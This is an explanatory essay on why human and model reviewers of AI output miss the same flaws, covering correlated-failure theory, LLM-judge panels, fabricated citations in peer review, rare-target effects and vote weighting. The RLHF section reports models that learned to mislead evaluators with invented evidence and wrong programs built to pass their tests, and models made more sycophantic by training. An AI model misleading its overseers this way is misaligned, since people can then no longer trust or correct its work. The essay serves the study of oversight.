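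The effective number doesn't show any of this. In the visible-and-invisible case, the error correlation on the flawed outputs is 0.67, which makes five reviewers equivalent to 1.4. In a different set of 20 flaws, everyone catches six, and each reviewer catches each of the other fourteen one time in seven. The average catch rate is again 40%, the correlation is 0.64 and five reviewers are again equivalent to 1.4. But an any-of-five rule finds 13.5 of these flaws and an any-of-ten rule finds 17, while both rules find 10 in the visible-and-invisible case. Two panels can therefore have the same effective number even though adding reviewers would let one find nearly every flaw and the other find no more.

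The problem is worse if someone measures the correlation over all 1,000 outputs, which is natural when both kinds of error are recorded. Even when reviewers err independently on flawed outputs and independently on sound ones, their errors have a correlation of 0.10 over the whole set, because the flawed outputs are harder for all of them. Making half the flaws invisible raises the correlation only to 0.16. The effective number of reviewers in a panel of five drops from 3.5 to 3.1, which few people would worry about, but the number of flaws that the any-of-five rule catches falls by almost half.

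### Why working separately isn't enough

The visible and invisible flaws are a simple case of a model from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. The method assumes that separately written programs will fail on different inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, questioned that assumption. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of a population of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random and never communicate, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

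average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the first term. Even when programmers are chosen independently, their programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

For a review panel, θ is the share of possible reviewers who would miss a given flaw. In the visible-and-invisible case, θ is 0.2 for half the flaws and 1 for the other half. Its average is 0.6 and its variance is 0.16, so two reviewers both miss a flaw with probability 0.6² + 0.16 = 0.52. The error correlation is the variance divided by 0.6 × 0.4, which gives the 0.67 mentioned above.

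Eckhardt and Lee calculated how often a majority fails by working out Condorcet's sum for each input and averaging the results. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried several patterns. In one, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no more than 10% of programs failed on any one input. If programs failed independently, five would have been enough to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but with difficulty varying in this way, it took seventeen.

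In that case, more versions always help. But if more than half of programmers would fail on some inputs, a majority vote becomes certain to fail on those inputs as versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven versions are better than any larger number, and another in which any vote is worse than a single program. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. A large panel that acts when 20% of its members object will miss every flaw that more than 80% of reviewers would miss. A panel that acts on a single objection can catch any flaw that at least some reviewers would notice, but it needs to be large to catch those that almost nobody would.

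Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all of this, for much the same reason that the effective number fails above. The whole distribution of difficulty matters, especially its hard end.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which became the best-known work on the subject. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were instructed not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

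Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The statistical test for independence gave a value about 100 standard deviations from the one expected if failures were independent.

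When errors are rare, even a moderate correlation between them can make joint failures much more common. Two programs from different universities had a correlation of only 0.22 between their errors. One failed 2,297 times and the other 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, which is more than a third of the second program's failures.

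Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two arrangements that the chosen method has to cover. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

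The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the method might still improve reliability. But the experiment shows convincingly that people who work separately, at different places, can still make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Checking someone else's work for errors is a different task from writing a program, but there is no obvious reason why reviewers would not share mistakes too. The method is attracting interest again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply.

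### When everyone reads the same evidence

Reviewers on a panel usually see the same material, which also limits how much adding reviewers can help. Condorcet's theorem in effect treats each juror as having independent access to the facts. Franz Dietrich and Christian List analyzed jurors who all rely on the same body of evidence. In that case, adding jurors makes the majority better at interpreting the evidence, but its chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

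For example, suppose that the material given to reviewers supports the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, and that each reviewer independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. Each reviewer is right about the output 74% of the time. If nine such reviewers erred independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. Because they share the same material, the majority is right 88% of the time, and adding more reviewers could not raise that above 90%.

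The AI summary that gave "worsening control" as the reason for a change in a patient's diabetes medication is an example of this. One clinician with the full record caught the error, but ten who read only the summary would probably all have accepted it. When reviewers miss errors because they lack evidence, giving an existing reviewer access to the source will probably help more than adding another reviewer.

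### Nine models, two votes

The most thorough recent measurements of error correlation come from panels of language models, because researchers can easily have them judge thousands of items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Newer models have since replaced most of them. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs, drawn equally from those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label served as the right answer.

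The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five models were already equivalent to 1.96, so the last four added 0.22. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

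Agreement was a poor guarantee of a correct answer. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that the figure would be about 0.02% if the models' errors were independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) explains why unanimity normally looks so persuasive. On a question with two possible answers, if K independent advisers are each right with probability p, a unanimous answer is right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K). For advisers who are right 70% of the time, this gives 92.7% with three advisers and 99.95% with nine. The formula doesn't hold if the advisers share errors, and a person looking at the votes can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right.

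Kohli repeated the test on two other language datasets and on a set of answer pairs, each with one answer known to be better. On all three, the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers, so someone choosing a panel in advance couldn't count on doing as well. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

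Weighting the judges' votes recovered little of the shortfall. Standard methods that give more weight to judges who seem more reliable closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. A method that weights judges by how their errors correlate closed 21% of the gap on the paired answers, but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset. This fits the visible-and-invisible example, since no weighting can recover a flaw that nobody flagged.

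Item difficulty and debatable answers may account for part of the shortfall. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the gap. But items that are hard for people need not be hard for models. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the relevant θ is the share of models that would get an item wrong, and variation in θ could explain much of the remaining gap. Some of the right answers are also debatable. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these were in the third that people disagreed about most. On average, about 35% of people had chosen the answer that the models gave, so some of those "errors" may be defensible readings. The paired answers are a useful check because their correct choices did not come from a vote, and there the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44.

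In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation between errors among weaker models. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of instruction. On pairs of answers with a known better choice, the average correlation was 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models the correlation was 0.44, the same as Kohli found on a similar test.

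Both studies found that judges from different developers shared errors almost as much as judges from the same developer. The causes may not apply to people, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers make independent errors just because they come from different institutions.

The experiments by Hossain and colleagues also show that the effective number can be a misleading measure of a panel's quality. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models on their own had an effective number of only 1.4 but reached 93.3%. The effective number measures how much a panel adds to its members, so accurate judges who rarely add anything to each other can still beat a more diverse panel of weaker ones.

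In another test, they kept the votes of the ten small models fixed and reversed the reference labels on some pairs. To simulate a group of judges with a shared weakness, they chose pairs where judges biased toward an answer's position had backed the wrong answer. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while accuracy on the decisions with the strongest agreement fell to 79%. By the usual measure, the panel had become more independent, although it was making more mistakes.

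Shared errors can also distort comparisons between AI systems. If ten judges who share errors each vote on the same 100 pairs of outputs, their 1,000 votes provide less evidence than 1,000 independent votes would. Hossain and colleagues found that, in one category of questions, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each pair once did not. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of comparisons. A team that uses a human panel to compare two models should likewise count each pair of outputs once, however many reviewers vote on it.

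### Are people more independent?

Kohli also estimated the effective number for a panel of ten people, at 4.0 to 5.8 depending on the dataset, and took this to suggest that the problem is specific to language models. The estimate implies error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. If the same correlations held for people who review AI output, a panel of five would be worth three to four independent reviewers.

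The method can't support that conclusion because it treats the answer that most of the 100 people gave as the right one for each item. It therefore counts a mistake as correct when most people make it, and counts the minority who avoided it as wrong. This removes the errors that would do the most damage to a panel.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 reviewers judge all 1,000 outputs, half the flaws are invisible, and the majority verdict serves as the reference. About 80 reviewers flag each visible flaw, so those ten outputs count as flawed. Nobody flags the ten outputs with invisible flaws, so they count as sound, and every reviewer gets credit for passing them. Measured against this reference, reviewers appear to catch 80% of flaws instead of 40%, the correlation between their errors on flawed outputs appears to be 0 instead of 0.67, and a panel of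 five appears to be worth five independent reviewers.

The comparison with models is also uneven because people supplied the reference answers. An error that most people make becomes the reference answer and isn't counted, while an error that most models make still is. If 51 people chose one answer and 49 chose another, the human errors would look almost random. But if all nine models sided with the 49, their answers would add to the evidence that models err together.

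The other weakness is that Kohli did not follow real people from item to item. The ten "reviewers" were random draws from each item's pool of labels, which erases anything particular people have in common. This matters little for a panel picked at random from the same crowd, because Eckhardt and Lee's model makes the same assumption and the average correlation comes out about right. But members of a review panel often have the same training and guidelines, so two of them are likely to share more errors than two strangers would.

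There is less evidence that doesn't depend on a majority. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined experts' forecasts on questions whose answers later became known. The accuracy of their middle estimates was modestly dependent between experts, which is more encouraging than the figures for models. But agreement between experts did not predict how well their panel performed. These experts were also estimating quantities, and making a slightly wrong estimate is different from missing a flaw entirely.

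The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to the task, and it used deliberately planted faults, so the correct answers did not depend on majority opinion. If its success rates for the billing defect (9 in 12) and the class-times defect (1 in 12) held for reviewers in general, the difference in difficulty alone would produce an error correlation of 0.46 across the two defects, and five reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The correlation would probably be lower over a fuller range of defects, because these were the easiest and hardest in the study and each rate comes from only twelve people.

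## Why do people who check AI output miss the same failures?

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes, without explaining why, that some flaws are harder than others for everybody to catch. The reasons matter because a team can remove some of them with a better instruction, but adding reviewers won't remove the others.

### Nobody has the job of checking

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, accepted about a quarter of the 21,575 papers it received in 2025. At least three reviewers read each paper. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented references, then scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 citations to works that don't exist or whose details are badly wrong. These citations appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

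Some of the citations were obviously fake. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another listed "John Smith and Jane Doe". In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted all 100 by hand and counted 66 complete inventions, 27 that mixed real and false details, and 4 with a working identifier that leads to a different paper. Ansari offers two explanations for why reviewers missed them. The simpler one, that checking references isn't part of a reviewer's normal routine, seems better. He also argues that such citations look right in several ways at once, with a title that suits the field, familiar names or a link that opens. That may explain why a reviewer who glanced at the list was fooled, but it can't explain how "Firstname Lastname" got through.

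The conference's own documents support this. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) list quality, clarity, significance and originality as the criteria for judging a paper, and include no step for looking up references. NeurIPS's (2025) policy on language models made authors responsible for their references, so reviewers could reasonably assume the authors had checked them. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports that the conference's board said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations. But flagging a fake reference you happen to notice takes much less work than searching for every title in the list.

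Adding reviewers helps very little when each one is unlikely to look. If each reviewer had a 2% chance of looking up a given reference, at least one of three reviewers would check it about 6% of the time, and at least one of ten about 18% of the time. One person assigned to check the reference list would do far better.

The board also said that false references do not necessarily invalidate "the content of the papers themselves". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. This is a fair point about the science, and a reviewer who skips the references to spend longer on the proofs may be choosing sensibly. Jessica, in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, replies that citations are there to support claims, and that conferences should treat invented citations like invented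 results. The 2025 policy is closer to her view, since it lists unverified references from a language model among the violations that could prevent a paper's publication. Whoever is right, the organizers of a panel need to decide beforehand whether a false reference counts as a flaw. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a panel that overlooked a false reference missed a flaw.

GPTZero benefits from alarming findings, and Goldman reports that ICLR, another large conference, has hired it to check submissions. The company says its staff verified every flagged citation by hand, which matters because automated scans can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) originally put the share of fabricated references in surveys of language-model research at 17%. A second audit, using the papers' source files, found about 0.14%. The original figure came from mistakes in extracting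 and classifying citations.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who have no detection product to sell, provide better evidence in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references and compared the share they couldn't match to any real work with the share before language models became common, so that they wouldn't count ordinary errors as inventions. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. The sample leaves out preprints that were never published. Some of those may have been rejected because a reviewer noticed the references, so the true catch rate could be higher than 15%.

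At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, false references passed review even though checking them was somebody's job. ACL (2026) requires authors to verify that every cited work is real, and its reviewers found many false references, which led to rejections. Yet a final check, in which people confirmed the results of an automated scan, found false references in over 100 papers that had passed review. ACL doesn't say how many the reviewers found, so nobody can calculate their catch rate. But the result suggests that even willing reviewers miss many false references when checking them is one duty among many.

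### Training removes the errors that people notice

Training a model on people's ratings of its output is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A second model (the reward model) usually learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook some kind of error, training does not discourage it.

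Training that removes mostly visible flaws can alone lower a reviewer's catch rate. In the version of the running example where half of the 20 flaws are invisible, suppose that training removes eight of the ten visible flaws and none of the invisible ones. The model is better, with 12 flawed outputs instead of 20. But the average reviewer now catches 13% of the flaws instead of 40%, and a panel of any size can find at most two.

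A more worrying possibility is that training makes wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. It used two small models, one that answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

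After training, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. The evaluators also approved far more of the wrong answers:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
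| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On programming, the catch rate therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. Even if evaluators erred independently, the chance that three would all approve a wrong program would rise from 2.6% to 11%.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's work, so a panel could not have avoided the problem by dropping a few gullible members. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the extra errors. Those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

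However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic. On the reading task, the model was given only the opening of each passage during training, which was usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model was given none of the passage. A model trained this way can hardly do better than produce convincing guesses. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, correctness rose along with the reward.

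They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming experiment, they found a milder version of the problem, with about 30% of the task descriptions cut short, and doubted that this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in practice and that real raters can't read every source either. The human results still show that people can become much worse at catching errors when a model learns to persuade a judge who lacks the facts, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

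Later theory also suggests that the effect depends on circumstances. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training makes a model more likely to agree with mistaken users if answers that do so are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. The same presumably holds for other errors that raters like. The problem should be smaller if developers can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did so, the resulting models misled people far less often.

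*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that research alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Deploying a powerful system to see whether it misbehaves is unsafe, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment of such evidence is systematically flawed, and that agents trained on it would tend to make the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In most fields, later results would expose these errors, but in alignment the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

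They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. This seems to be a different problem from the first, and probably an easier one. If training has left only the errors in people's blind spots, adding reviewers with the same blind spots won't catch them. But a mistake that no person would make may be obvious to reviewers who know to look for it, so a checklist of known model failures could help.

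Bowkis and colleagues add that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to repeat each other's errors. A panel that approves ten papers may therefore have approved the same mistake ten times. They tested none of this in an experiment, and they acknowledge that many errors in today's AI research are still relatively easy to catch. The argument is strongest for work where nobody can check the answer, and much weaker for work such as a program with a complete specification.

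### Reviewers ask the same tool

If two reviewers paste an output into the same chatbot and accept its verdict, the panel counts one opinion twice. This can do a lot of damage even if they do it only some of the time. Suppose that five reviewers each adopt the same tool's verdict on a random half of the outputs and judge the rest alone. The tool has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as each reviewer, and it errs independently of them. Each reviewer's rates therefore stay the same, so checking them individually wouldn't reveal the problem. But a panel that requires two flags catches 10.9 of the 20 flawed outputs instead of 13.3, and its false alarms rise from 22 to 47. A single reviewer raises 49, so the panel loses nearly all of its advantage on false alarms.

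Conferences have tried to limit this with rules. NeurIPS barred its 2025 reviewers from sharing submissions with any language model, though they could use one to understand a concept or polish their wording. NeurIPS (2026) now requires reviewers of position papers to commit to not using AI tools to write their reviews. For papers on datasets and evaluation, NeurIPS (2026) warns that it may investigate low-quality reviews for inappropriate AI use. Such rules are hard to enforce. A commenter on Jessica's post quotes an email in which AISTATS, a smaller conference, said that 15 papers went from acceptance to rejection because an author had broken its ban on AI-written reviews. That count includes only people whom the organizers caught and whose papers were close enough to the acceptance threshold to drop below it.

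Estimates of actual use are much higher. Pangram Labs, which like GPTZero sells detection software, analyzed about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as entirely AI-written. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, just over half of about 1,600 academics said they had used AI tools in peer review. The best-known estimate for paid raters is older and rests on a small sample. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarizing task.

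These figures don't show how often reviewers adopt a tool's errors. Someone who reads a paper closely, reaches a verdict and then asks a chatbot to tidy the prose has still made an independent judgment, and detecting AI-written prose doesn't reveal whether that happened. But given these figures, it isn't safe to assume that reviewers follow rules against using AI. Giving each reviewer a different tool wouldn't help much either, because Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

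### Rare flaws are easier to miss

People who seldom find what they are looking for become more likely to miss it. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. They asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also decided faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

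A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, used simulated X-rays of luggage. As targets became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, they had raised their threshold for saying "yes" but were no worse at telling targets from other objects. Searching in pairs did not remove the effect. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped, and people kept the lower threshold for a while after targets became rare again.

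The lenient and strict versions of the reviewer in the running example differ in this way. A team that tested a reviewer on a set where half the outputs were flawed might measure the lenient version's catch rate of 65%. In everyday work, where only 2% of outputs are flawed, the same reviewer might catch 40%, as the strict version does.

A stricter personal threshold for flagging problems harms a panel less than a shared blind spot does, because each reviewer misses more but they do not necessarily miss the same things. Two people who each independently miss 30% of targets would both miss only 9%, close to what one person misses when targets are common. A panel can recover much of the loss by requiring fewer reviewers to flag an item before acting on it. Giving up early is probably worse, because reviewers who stop reading when they have found nothing are likely to read the same opening pages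 and skip the same appendix.

Some of the laboratory effect may come from haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 with fairly simple pictures and let people correct their last answer. This largely eliminated misses of rare targets, which suggests that many people had seen the target just after pressing the wrong key. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe allowed corrections with harder, luggage-like pictures in 2009, people still missed many rare targets.

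Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancers are very rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, compared with about 12% when they read the same set in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer. This is strong evidence because the images were identical. But reading code or prose differs from searching an image, and the closest evidence for reading is a small comparison in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people rarely fixed a silent defect that came after a correct task.

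### A wrong intuition can move a whole crowd

Even careful reviewers who share no tools can make the same mistake if the wrong answer comes to mind first. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson, Jeff Galak and Shane Frederick tested this in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (2011) with football fans who bet more than $20,000 over a season. The fans bet against a point spread, a handicap for the stronger team. If the spread is seven, a bet on that team pays only if it wins by more than seven points.

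The researchers set the spreads too high, so that betting on the favorite was usually a mistake. The crowd bet on favorites anyway, even when the researchers had told people that the spreads were unfair to favorites, and the tendency grew stronger as the season went on. People seem to have taken their wins as proof of good judgment and explained away their losses. A larger crowd would have made the same bets more consistently.

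Asking people to estimate how many points a team would win or lose by did remove the bias, and it made the crowd's predictions more accurate. A likely reason is that "Will the favorite beat the spread?" is hard, and people answered the easier question of who would win. Estimating the points makes them think about the margin.

The researchers chose spreads so that a common intuition would be wrong, and many intuitions are reliable. But reviewers of AI output face a similar temptation to answer an easy question, "Does this look like a correct function?", instead of the hard one, "Is this function correct?" They might do better if they wrote down what the function should return for two back-to-back classes before looking at what it does return. Nobody in the football study tried this on code, but in the coding study, tests aimed at a risk specific to the task usually exposed the defect.

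## How should separate judgments be combined into one?

A flagging threshold gives every flag the same weight, regardless of which reviewer raised it or how certain they were. Some panels know that one member is better than the rest, or collect probabilities instead of a yes or no. Several methods use this extra information, but each relies on assumptions about the reviewers and can do worse than a plain vote if those assumptions are wrong.

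### Weighting reviewers by skill

Suppose that reviewers answer a yes-or-no question independently, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each reviewer has a known probability p of being right. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), showed that the panel is right most often if it gives each reviewer the weight

w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

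and chooses the answer with the larger total. The rule follows from multiplying odds. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of that answer by 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with weights of 2.20 and 0.41. A reviewer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and the vote of one who is usually wrong counts for the other side.

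Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of a panel with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. Under the weighted vote, which is right 92.7% of the time, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

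In a panel of three, weighting can only result in a simple majority or in following the best member. If the members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the panel should follow the third and ignore the others. If the first member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, analyzes the best rules for independent panels of up to five.

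A single p for each reviewer doesn't work when flaws are rare. The reviewer in the running example has an overall accuracy of 94%, but using that figure would make a pass count as heavily as a flag, although a flag is much stronger evidence. The panel needs two weights for each reviewer, the log likelihood ratios for a flag and for a pass. For this reviewer, they are 2.08 and −0.46.

Suppose a specialist who catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs joins two of the usual reviewers. If a missed flaw is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, weighting their votes means the panel should act when the specialist flags an output or both of the others do.

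| Rule | Flawed outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 980) | Loss, at 10 units per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 14.0 | 20 | 80 |
| Any of three | 17.8 | 113 | 135 |
| Two of three | 9.9 | 4 | 105 |
| Specialist, or both others | 15.0 | 22 | 72 |

Both equal-weight rules do worse than the specialist working alone. The weighted rule does slightly better than the specialist, but it requires two more people to read 1,000 outputs each.

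### Estimating skill from few items

These figures assume that each reviewer's accuracy is known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies panels that have to estimate it from past answers. No rule is then best for every possible mix of abilities. Putting the estimates straight into the formula can also give one reviewer far too much weight. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of a perfect score on ten test items, and a perfect score gives an infinite weight, so this person would outvote everyone else combined. For small samples, the paper analyzes a less extreme weight, the measured accuracy minus one half. It is never infinite, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

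Rare flaws make the estimation harder still, because 1,000 outputs may contain only 20 flawed ones on which to measure a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer whose true rate is 40% has about a one in four chance of scoring 25% or lower, or 55% or higher, on those 20. Even if five reviewers were equally good, their best and worst scores would differ by about 25 percentage points on average. Weighting reviewers by these scores would mostly reward luck.

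This may be part of why plain voting does so well in practice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, notes that a simple majority is surprisingly hard to beat consistently with more sophisticated weighting schemes.

The formula also assumes that voters err independently. When they don't, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing them into blocs so that errors correlate within a bloc but not between blocs. The panel finds the best rule inside each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and weights the bloc as if it were one voter. For example, if three of five reviewers rely on the same chatbot, they could form one bloc and the other two could vote separately. This is sensible advice, but it requires knowing which reviewers' errors are correlated.

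Shapley and Grofman also describe a case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. A unanimous vote is then always wrong, so the panel does best by following a two-to-one majority and reversing a unanimous verdict. Reviewers of AI output are unlikely to err in this pattern, because questions that are hard for all of them usually lead them to err together.

### Choosing a few good judges

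A simpler way to use skill is to pick several good judges and weight them equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested this on about 31,700 numerical estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. They ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged the top few judges' current estimates. Groups of three to six consistently beat the top-ranked judge and did about as well as the whole crowd or better.

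One reason is that past performance can be a fair guide to which judges are good but still a poor guide to which one is best. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005, but over the next six months his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Averaging the top five judges avoids the need to identify the best one.

The other reason is that errors cancel when some estimates are too high and others too low. Many people don't expect this. Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people per event, and asked 96 adults how large the error would be if they averaged all five forecasts. Sixty-seven said 30, which would be right only if none of the errors cancelled.

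The published version of this research calls the method a "select crowd". In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll says it suits cases with 30 to 100 people to choose from. A review panel is usually smaller than that, so the finding is more useful for choosing a panel's members than for discarding some of them later.

Ranking reviewers by accuracy alone can put someone who approves everything unread above people who find flaws. A team could avoid this by ranking reviewers on both catch rate and false-alarm rate, with a penalty for each kind of error.

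*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) compared weighting and selection on a task closer to reviewing. Through a phone app, 315 people, more than half of them medical students, sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Most of the pictures were for training, and the app told people whether they had been right. The researchers used those results to rank and weight people, then tested the methods on 1,511 other pictures, each with 21 to 25 judgments. The reference labels for cancers came from tissue samples, so they didn't depend on a vote.

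Plain voting was right on 78.2% of the test pictures, compared with 74.7% for an average dermatologist in an earlier study. Eight judgments per picture were enough to match the dermatologist. These were the gains over plain voting with all the judgments:

| Method | Accuracy | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 78.2% | |
| Best-ranked person only | 78.0% | −0.2 |
| Votes weighted by training accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 |
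| Plain vote of the seven best-ranked people | 80.3% | 2.1 |
| Four best-ranked people, weighted by each person's typical mistakes | 80.5% | 2.3 |

Logarithmic weights based on overall accuracy also reached 79.6%. Accounting for how common each lesion type was improved the best methods by roughly three to four points. It also made the panel more likely to choose common types, so it tended to do slightly worse on rare ones.

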